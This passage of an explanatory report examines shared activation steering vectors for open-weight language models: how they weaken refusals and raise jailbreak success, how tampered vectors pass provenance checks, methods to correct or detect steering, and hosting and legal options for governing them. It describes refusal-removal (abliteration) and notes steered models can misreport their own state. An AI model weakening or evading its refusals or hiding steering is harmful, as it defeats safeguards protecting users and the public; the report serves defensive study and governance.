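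The strongest direction worked on only 35 of the 100 requests, and a direction that worked on one request often failed on the next. This makes a quick safety check unreliable. If a vector causes failures on 5 of the 100 requests, a tester who picks 10 of them at random will miss all 5 failures 58 per cent of the time. Compliance also varied by subject. With random steering, Llama complied with 13 per cent of the requests about fraud but only 0.1 per cent of those about economic harm.

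Korznikov and colleagues found that the harmful autoencoder directions had similarities close to zero with the refusal direction. This result and the March audit's can both be right, because the vectors came from different sources. A vector made from contrasting examples of a trait such as sycophancy can easily pick up some of the refusal direction, while a random direction in a hidden state with thousands of numbers almost never does. Korznikov and colleagues think their vectors interfere with how the model forms a refusal. A clear overlap with the refusal direction is therefore a warning to someone checking a file, but a vector without one may still be unsafe.

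Vectors made for practical use have the same problem. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), vectors made from harmless data to improve compliance or produce JSON made jailbreaks substantially more successful. The vectors made the usual opening words of a refusal less likely, and a model that doesn't begin to refuse often goes on to answer.

### Reducing the safety cost

In August 2026, Li and Kasneci showed that a vector's maker can remove much of this side effect. Their method learns a direction to remove from each vector, rather than relying on the known refusal direction. It searches for the direction whose removal best restores refusals of harmful requests, while limiting how much the intended trait changes and how many more harmless requests the model refuses.

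The method subtracts from the steering vector its projection onto the learned direction, then rescales the result to the original length. Suppose the vector is (4, 3), where the first number produces the trait and the second causes the damage, so the learned direction is (0, 1). Subtracting the projection leaves (4, 0), and rescaling to the original length of 5 gives (5, 0).

Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness on three models. They made harmful requests plainly and with six kinds of jailbreak, three of which were absent from the method's training data. The table shows the average attack success rate, with the rate for the worst combination of trait and jailbreak in brackets.

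| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
| Original vector | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

The corrected vectors had about 105 per cent of the original effect on behaviour in Qwen 7B, 113 per cent in Llama and 88 per cent in Qwen 14B. Li and Kasneci suggest that the harmful part had been counteracting the trait. Rescaling may also contribute, since it raised the trait's share from 4 to 5 in the example above.

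The correction is sometimes incomplete. At the highest strength tested, the corrected corrigibility vector still raised Llama's attack success rate by 12.5 points under one jailbreak, compared with 47.2 points for the original. Averages across the three traits don't show this exception. The corrected vectors also raised Llama's refusal rate on borderline but harmless requests by up to about 4 percentage points over the original vectors.

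Each vector needs its own correction, so a website couldn't clean every upload with one standard filter. In Li and Kasneci's tests on Qwen 7B, a sycophancy vector raised attack success 10.6 points above the unsteered level. Removing the average of the directions learned for the three traits from the vector reduced that increase to 4.7 points. A correction learned for that sycophancy vector brought attack success 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

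Learning a correction took more than 3,500 prompts and, for the smaller models, about 90 minutes on a data-centre processor. That is too much to expect of someone who only wants shorter answers, but a maker could do it once before publishing. The result is still a fixed vector that fits in an ordinary control-vector file. A stranger couldn't tell from the numbers that the vector had been corrected, so the maker would have to say so and publish the test results.

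### Hashes, signatures and model cards

A maker can publish a cryptographic hash, or digest, of a vector file so users can check that they have an identical copy. SHA-256, the most common kind, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single number in the file gives a completely different result.

Comparing directions works better than comparing hashes for recognising a slightly altered copy of a vector, because even a small change to the numbers changes the hash. For example, doubling every number in (3, 4) gives (6, 8), which has a different hash but the same direction, so the two vectors have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. A user can get the original effect from the doubled vector by halving the strength. Remaking a vector from the same prompts can also change the hash, because Vogel's library uses random numbers.

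A hash on a web page also offers little protection against someone who takes over the maker's account, because they can replace the hash along with the file. The maker can add a digital signature by signing the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can't produce a valid signature for a different file.

The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, has a model-signing tool that signs a list of hashes covering every file in a package. This would suit jukofyork's sets, where replacing a debias file would change what the style files do. Makers can also sign under a pseudonym, which lets users confirm that two files came from the same person without learning who that is. But a signature proves only that the holder of a key approved those exact files. A maker can sign a vector that weakens refusals,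 whether or not they know it does.

Publishing the prompts and code gives stronger evidence of where a vector came from, because users can remake it and compare the two. But a match doesn't prove that the vector is harmless. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi et al., 2026) shows that someone can tamper with the example texts so that the vector passes this check, does its advertised job and still weakens refusals. The paper concludes that users must test shared vectors on harmful requests as well as on the ordinary requests they are meant for.

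Removing the known refusal direction undid about 82 per cent of the damage from these tampered vectors, far more than in the March audit. This is probably because the tampering had pushed them towards that one direction, while ordinary vectors disturb refusals in several ways. The repair can therefore work well against deliberate tampering but poorly against accidental side effects.

Most of what users know about a vector comes from its model card, the description its maker writes for the download page. A good card gives the intended use, the source of the data, test results and known faults. Hugging Face doesn't require any of this for an upload, and nobody routinely checks that cards are accurate. GGUF files also have optional fields for an author, a source and a base model, so makers could keep some of this information in the vector file itself. Anyone can edit those fields, so they need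 a signature too.

### Base-model links

A card on Hugging Face can also link to the model that a file came from. The links have four categories: fine-tuned model, adapter, quantised copy and merged model. None of them fits a steering vector, which probably explains why the site lists one of gghfez's sets as an adapter and another as a quantised model.

Vectors filed under the wrong category are harder to find and count. For example, gghfez's vectors for GLM-4.6 appear among LoRA files in the model's adapters, so someone looking for every vector made for that model would have to search by name. A link also usually points to a model's page rather than one exact file. The digest in *Vivy1* avoids this problem, but it is stored in a separate list that users can lose.

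Records are patchy even for complete models, as Lin and colleagues found when they searched for uncensored ones. Records for vectors are probably worse, since makers have no suitable category to choose and some publish no description.

### Checking a vector before using it

Someone who wants ornate prose for their own stories may need only a few trial replies. Someone who plans to offer a steered model to other people should check much more:

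1. **Source.** Download the file from the maker's own page, compare its hash and check any signature.
2. **Model.** Confirm the exact checkpoint and quantisation, then try to reproduce one of the maker's sample replies.
3. **Direction.** Compare the vector, layer by layer, with known directions for the same model, especially the refusal direction.
4. **Behaviour.** Run the same ability and safety tests without the vector and at several strengths, including the strongest one that users will be able to choose.

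The third step needs a refusal direction for that model, which people could misuse, so a research group or hosting site is better placed to do it than most users. Skipping this step matters little if the tests in the fourth step are thorough, because low overlap with the refusal direction wouldn't have ruled out a problem with the vector.

The safety tests should include harmful requests on many subjects, with and without simple jailbreaks, and harmless requests that an overly cautious model might refuse. If users can choose negative strengths, the tests have to cover those too. In Li and Kasneci's experiments, the original vectors weakened Llama's refusals at both positive and negative strengths.

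Someone also has to judge each reply as a whole. When Korznikov and colleagues applied the "brand identity" direction through a public steering service, the model sometimes began with a disclaimer and then gave the harmful answer. A program that searches for phrases such as "I'm not going to" would count such a reply as a refusal.

This is a fair amount of work, but one computer can do it. Asking 100 harmful requests in three ways, without the vector and at four strengths, produces 1,500 replies. At ten seconds each, that takes a little over four hours. A perfect result still leaves some doubt. If a vector caused failures 3 per cent of the time, 100 independent requests would miss the problem about once in 20 tries:

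0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

Users who combine vectors need to test the combination, since the sum can point in a different direction from either vector. They should also repeat the tests when they change the model, its quantisation or the steering software.

### Detecting steering after the fact

An investigator may have a finished conversation but no vector file. The text may not show whether anyone used steering, because a prompt, an adapter or chance could also produce a cruel or flattering reply. An investigator who has the model could calculate how likely it was to write those words without steering. A very low probability would suggest that something had changed, but the change could be a hidden system prompt or a different quantisation instead of steering.

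Access to the running system makes the task much easier. The investigator can feed the same text to the suspect system and to a clean copy of the model, then compare their hidden states. If someone steered the model by adding a vector, the difference between the hidden states at the first steered layer is the same for every steered token.

For example, if two tokens have hidden states of (1, 2) and (5, 0) in the clean copy, and (1, 4) and (5, 2) in the suspect system, each token's state has shifted by (0, 2). That shift is the steering vector multiplied by its strength, so the investigator can recover it without finding the file. With projection removal, the shifts vary in size but all lie along one line.

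Fine-tuning leaves traces in the hidden state too. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that training a model on a narrow subject shifts its hidden states enough for simple tools to reveal the subject. Fine-tuning also changes the checkpoint's hash, but steering doesn't because it leaves the weights unchanged. An inspector who checks only the model file will therefore miss the steering.

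Models can sometimes detect that they are being steered. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added vectors for particular concepts to the hidden states of Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the most favourable settings. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa then trained open-weight models for the task, and their best model detected about 95 per cent of vectors for concepts it hadn't seen in training.

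A company could use a model trained this way to check whether someone had interfered with its system. The training would be much less useful against the owner of a local model, who can run a copy without it. A vector might also distort what the model reports about itself. Vogel's honesty vectors, for example, changed what Mistral-7B said about its own conduct. A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that nobody is steering it.

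## Who could govern shared vectors, and how

Websites that host steering vectors, makers of the programs that load them, model developers, businesses that sell access to modified models, and governments could each try to limit the spread of a harmful vector. The argument that they would all fail has four premises:

1. The files are tiny, so people can send them by email or chat.
2. Copies cost almost nothing, and nobody can recall them.
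3. People who have the right prompts can remake a deleted vector, in minutes for a small model.
4. People use vectors on their own computers, where nobody else can see.

All four premises are largely true, and together they show that nobody can make a published vector unobtainable. They give less reason to doubt that a measure could reduce the number of people who use a harmful file, and that can be enough to make the measure worth taking.

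### What the futility argument leaves out

A steering vector file is small, so it is easy to pass to someone who already wants it, but a stranger has to find both the file and the page that explains how to use it. If a host deletes that page, it removes the file and the instructions.

Copies of a vector can last indefinitely, but each one works properly only on the model it was made for. When users move to a newer model, somebody has to make and publish a new vector, which gives the host another chance to act. The chance may be brief, since modified copies of GLM-5.3 were online within days of its release.

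Someone with the skill and the hardware can remake a vector quickly, at least for a small model, but a user who only knows how to copy and paste can't do it at all. This is why antirez hesitated to publish his own.

Because local use is private, a rule about what people ask their models is almost impossible to enforce. However, uploading, advertising and selling a vector are visible, so a law can restrict the supply of vectors without anyone monitoring how people use them.

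A few accounts supply most of the modified models that people download, so a host could also control most downloads by regulating those accounts. But popular makers could move to another site and take their users with them. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports that the alternatives to Hugging Face are far less popular for language models, and that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on one of them, ModelScope. Its author nevertheless doubts that top-down control will work, because no single provider can enforce a policy on everyone. He wants researchers to track who releases and uses these models so that communities can develop norms and regulate themselves.

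Deleting a vector from its public page should work better against harms from casual use, such as a lonely person trying out a manipulative companion, than against a determined attacker. Suppose 1,000 people would download a refusal-removing vector. After the host deletes it, 800 give up, 150 find a copy and 50 make their own. Use has fallen by 80 per cent, but if ten of the original 1,000 were planning serious crimes, they are probably among the 200 who kept trying.

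### What Hugging Face allows and removes

Hugging Face's content policy already covers some harmful files. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause against content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices", and another clause covers content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company can remove content, disable access to it or suspend the account. It also reserves the right to act case by case on content outside its listed categories, though ConductAtlas notes that this clause doesn't define the criteria or specify whether users will get notice. Hugging Face could therefore remove a refusal vector without changing its policy, but the vector's maker couldn't easily predict whether it would.

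Instead of removing a model that the community flags as high risk, Hugging Face may show it less prominently, ask the owner to make it private, or gate it so that users have to request access or accept conditions before downloading. Gating would suit a vector that security researchers need but casual users don't. It would do little if the owner approved everyone automatically.

Enforcement has been uneven. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an investigation for the news site Transformer, that Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July 2026. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. The same maker still offered another abliterated version whose name did not mention that use. Users had to accept conditions to get the files, and the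 maker claimed that the model refused only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests.

A policy based on what a model is designed for could explain this difference, because removing refusals doesn't show that the maker intended an attack. But other models marketed for offensive hacking also stayed up. The makers of one said it had produced working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what someone types) in their tests. Hugging Face didn't respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one model and not the others.

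Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a similar gap for image models. It found dozens of models made to produce pornographic images of female celebrities, which Hugging Face's content policy forbids. The models had explicit file names, so Hugging Face could have found them with a simple search. Vectors would be harder to find because some have no description and others are listed under the wrong category.

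Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for about $12.9 billion and promises to keep it open to models "from every model builder". EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that the sale still needed regulatory clearance. According to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026), the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. The concentration that worries competition officials would also make a stricter hosting policy effective.

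It is hard to predict how a sale would affect moderation. Nvidia says its engineering could improve the platform's safety and model evaluation, and vectors would need such evaluation to be tested. But Nvidia also sells the processors that people use to run open-weight models, so it has a commercial reason to keep those models popular. Fortune (2026) reported that the heads of both companies signed a letter that year urging the US government to support open models rather than restrict them.

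GitHub, which hosts much of the code for steering, forbids projects that promote the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or sexual images of people without their consent. It judges projects in context, including how they are configured and marketed. For security research, GitHub assumes good intentions and allows material with both helpful and harmful uses. It may restrict such material in rare cases of very widespread abuse, to disrupt an ongoing attack. These rules would probably allow a refusal vector with a neutral description.

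### The argument over mass distribution

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a popular tool for removing refusals, opposes restrictions on hosting. He calls safety training "censorship" and says that removing it just "turns a model into an answering machine". He told NPR that restricting such models would entrench the power of those who still had them. He regards criminal use as a consequence of AI models being tools. He also says that most of the demand comes from legitimate research, according to a Taiwanese news report, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026). Nobody has measured this, because the use is private. WYSU's NPR story reports that he is working to keep his tool available if hosts start to take down abliterated models.

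Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, worries about how widely models with their safeguards removed are shared. He accepts that determined criminals can remove the safeguards themselves, but thinks offering the modified models to everyone is different. He calls these models "a natural magnet for the bad guys" and thinks there may need to be conversations with Hugging Face about hosting them. He also acknowledges that security professionals can use them to investigate flaws. His position is compatible with limiting public downloads while giving researchers access.

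Andrew Arditi, who led the 2024 paper on the refusal direction, told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He says he wants a middle way between models that developers control completely and models with nearly all their limits removed. He would like researchers to study ways of customising a model without removing every safeguard.

Steering could be one way to reduce unreasonable refusals, if researchers can make a vector that doesn't affect the reasonable ones. The results so far are mixed. Joad and colleagues removed refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, but Li and Kasneci removed most of the side effect that vectors for other traits had on safety.

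Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits of models without safeguards don't outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release.

Hugging Face's experience supports the case for defensive access. In July 2026, AI agents broke into the platform. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, Boudier (2026) writes that Hugging Face first tried and failed to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. He advises security teams to prepare an open model they can run themselves before they need it. This is a good reason for defenders to have capable local models, but it doesn't require a site to offer every modified version to anonymous users.

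Weidmann and Woodward disagree largely about who gains when a modified model becomes easy to download. Weidmann's case is strong if most of the additional users are researchers and people annoyed by unreasonable refusals, but Woodward's is stronger if they include many impulsive or poorly skilled criminals. A host could get some evidence by gating a few popular files and asking people why they want them, although criminals would lie.

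### What happened to image adapters on Civitai

Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, is the closest precedent for governing vectors. Many of its files are LoRA adapters that let an image model draw a particular person, character or style. Users download these files and combine them with an open-weight model on their own computers, as they would with a control vector.

In May 2025, Civitai banned models that recreate the likeness of real people. Payment companies had a large part in this. The site's card processor cut it off that month, and Civitai said it needed the ban to continue talks with other payment companies. It also cited new laws on intimate images and AI. The site still allowed some sexual content and other adapters, which have many harmless uses.

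The change removed a great deal from public view. 404 Media reports that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to research by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic at the University of Zurich. Some soon reappeared. 404 Media used the researchers' list of deleted models to look for copies, and found about 5,000 on Hugging Face. That is roughly one in ten:

5,000 / 50,000 = 10 per cent

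The other 90 per cent may still have circulated after the ban, as private copies or on sites that nobody searched. But a casual user could no longer find a celebrity's adapter on the site where most people looked for one. The move also shows the limits of action by a single host, because people can upload banned files to another site. Hugging Face did not respond to 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate the files.

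Vectors are harder to govern in this way. An adapter of a real person has an identifiable victim who can complain, and people can check what it does by generating a few images. A vector that makes a companion chatbot more manipulative has no particular victim until people use it, and its effect may become clear only over many conversations. Payment companies had influence over Civitai because it needed card payments to sell its services, but they have less over a hobbyist who uploads a free vector to Hugging Face.

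Vectors are easier to control than image adapters in one respect. A new image adapter often works on several models that share the same base, while a vector may lose much of its effect on a fine-tuned version. If a host removes the vector for a model's most popular version, users of other versions may therefore be left with a poor substitute.

### Software makers, developers and sellers

The developers of llama.cpp could make it harder to use vectors carelessly. Their program could compare a file's model hint with the loaded model, warn users when a vector has no signature, and display any safety results stored in the file. They couldn't enforce a ban this way, because anyone can delete a check from the public code. Small obstacles can still deter casual users, as Ollama's lack of a setting for control vectors probably did.

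Removing steering from these programs would do more harm than good. Users would lose harmless vectors for prose and useful research tools, but they could still run abliterated models, which don't need a steering feature.

Model developers can set conditions in a licence. Meta's Llama licences require users to follow an acceptable-use policy, while licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 allow almost any use. A licence gives a developer grounds to complain about a public upload, but it does not help the developer detect private use. It may also give less control over vectors than over edited models, because a vector contains none of the developer's parameters, while an abliterated checkpoint contains nearly all of them. It is legally unsettled whether a vector counts as a derivative of the model, and the answer could depend on the licence's wording.

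Developers have more influence before they release a model. They can filter dangerous material from the training data, vary the refusals they train on, or test what happens when someone removes those refusals, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss. If the modified model is too dangerous, they can keep the weights private.

Some businesses now sell access to models that don't refuse requests, so customers don't need a file or a powerful computer. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*, reports that Abliteration.ai launched a subscription service in September 2026. The company runs open-weight models after permanently removing their safeguards. Its website, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers an abliterated GLM-5.3 and lists security testing, research and government work among its uses. Customers can set their own rules for what the model may do and keep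 audit records.

This kind of service weakens the case for worrying about small vector files, because a beginner can pay for a hosted model instead of finding a compatible vector and running an 87-gigabyte checkpoint. It also weakens the claim that no one can control unrestricted use. A seller has a bank account and customers, and its servers process every request. It could check who its heaviest users are, limit what they do and close accounts after serious abuse.

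Abliteration.ai advertises "zero retention by default". If this applies to customers' requests and the model's replies, the company would have little to show an investigator afterwards. It could still block some abuse as it happened, because it has to process each request. A law requiring sellers to keep records would help investigators but would also expose security researchers' confidential work. Lawmakers could limit that exposure by requiring identity checks for large accounts instead of permanent storage of everyone's conversations.

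### What the law reaches

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to produce technical documentation and a summary of the training data, among other duties. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original, though this threshold is only indicative.

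A steering vector falls far below this. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. If a maker runs 100,000 tokens through a model with 8 billion parameters, the total is

2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 1.6 × 10¹⁵ operations

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, because the software also has to calculate how to adjust the parameters. For a training run of 15 trillion tokens, roughly the amount Meta used for Llama 3, the threshold is

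⅓ × 6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 2.4 × 10²³ operations

The maker could produce 150 million such vectors before reaching the threshold. Merging one into the model's weights would add very little computation, so the maker of an abliterated model would normally stay below the threshold too.

If modifiers can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original model took, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models the Act classes as posing systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. Even Anthropic's abliteration of GLM-5.3, which took 2,200 processor-hours, would probably fall below the lower threshold. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per processor, about the peak for an H100, it would have taken 8 × 10²¹ operations, about a quarter of that threshold.

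Although computing power is a reasonable measure of how much someone has trained a model, it is a poor guide to how much they have changed its refusals. A vector also doesn't change the model's parameters, so a model used with one may not count as modified. Lowering the computing threshold enough to cover vectors would impose paperwork on almost everyone who fine-tunes a model, and documents about training data would do little to prevent misuse.

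The EU's Digital Services Act also lets people report illegal content to hosts, which must accept and deal with the reports. This would help with a file that is already illegal, but it wouldn't require a host to remove a vector merely because it suppresses refusals.

The UK has targeted tools by their purpose. Its Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, made it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for generating child sexual abuse images. The definition covers anything made or adapted to create such images or help create them, including programs and electronic information. The maximum sentence was five years in prison.

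That wording is broad enough to cover a small add-on file. An adapter or steering vector made to help an image model produce abuse images would be electronic information adapted for that purpose, even though it can't produce an image by itself. The offence also covers possession, so police who found the file on a computer would not have to catch someone using it. It would not cover a general refusal vector for a text model, because nobody made it to produce abuse images, or a vector made to encourage fraud or violence.

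The government later proposed letting authorised organisations test whether models can produce abuse images. A host that wanted to test suspicious image adapters would need similar legal protection, because the test might otherwise be illegal.

The United States has a much less direct approach. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. Officials were to use tests of cyber capability to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". The framework is designed for developers with a new model to submit. It is very unlikely to reach a hobbyist's vector, which usually appears after the model's release, adds no new knowledge and isn't a complete model. It might still affect the risk indirectly, if a review leads a developer to delay releasing a dangerous model or to strengthen its safeguards.

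Evaluators can also review a model after it launches as a service but before its weights are released. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, began serving Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI published an assessment that found the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. The four days left before the planned release would leave little time to fix a problem, but a longer gap could let evaluators test for refusal removal while the developer could still change its plans.

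Other US commitments are looser. Wright (2026) reports in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China* that technology leaders at a White House summit in September signed a document agreeing that AI companies should "self-police". President Trump reportedly described the document as "morally binding", but it does not cover individuals who upload vectors anonymously.

### File type, stated purpose or tested effect

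A host or lawmaker could base a rule on the type of file, its maker's stated purpose, or the file's effects in tests. The table compares an example of each: a ban on all control vectors, a ban on files advertised for harm, and a restriction on files found to weaken refusals substantially.

| File | Ban on control vectors | Ban on harmful stated purpose | Restriction based on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
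| Vector for ornate prose with no safety effect | Removed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refusal vector advertised for hacking | Removed | Removed | Restricted |
| The same vector with no description | Removed | Allowed | Restricted |
| Abliterated model with no stated purpose | Allowed | Allowed | Restricted |
| Conciseness vector that weakens refusals by accident | Removed | Allowed | Restricted if the effect is large enough |

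A ban on control vectors would be the easiest to enforce, because GGUF files are labeled by type. It would also be the worst matched to the harm, because it would remove jukofyork's fiction vectors but still allow anyone to merge a refusal vector into a checkpoint and upload the result.

A rule about stated purpose needs no technical testing and still allows research. An advertisement for ransomware is also reasonable evidence of what the maker intends. But makers can avoid the rule by deleting a phrase from the description, and those who describe their files honestly are the easiest to catch. The rule works best when moderators can also consider the maker's other uploads, example outputs and discussions with users, as GitHub's policy on AI tools allows.

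Testing would treat a vector and an abliterated model alike if they had the same effect, and it could catch side effects the maker didn't know about. The cost would be considerable. Nvidia says that Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models. If each needed the four-hour safety check described earlier, the work would take one computer about 1,370 years:

3,000,000 × 4 / 8,760 ≈ 1,370

Testing files for large models would need much more powerful hardware. To reduce the work, a host could test only files that attract many downloads or complaints and ask makers to submit signed results for the rest. It would have to repeat some of the makers' tests itself.

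The host would also have to decide how much a vector may weaken a model's refusals. A warning on the page might be enough for Li and Kasneci's conciseness vector, while a vector that removed nearly all refusals from a model with advanced hacking skills could justify gating or removal. A sensible rule would therefore depend on the model's abilities as well as its refusals.

Steering strength makes this kind of rule harder to write, because a vector that strengthens refusals at a strength of 1 may weaken them at −1. A host that tests both signs may restrict a file made for safety. If it tests only the recommended setting, a maker can avoid restriction by recommending the harmless sign. A maker who wants to share only the protective effect could merge the vector into the model, but would then have to upload the whole checkpoint. Anyone with the original model could still recover the direction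 by subtracting its weights from the merged ones.
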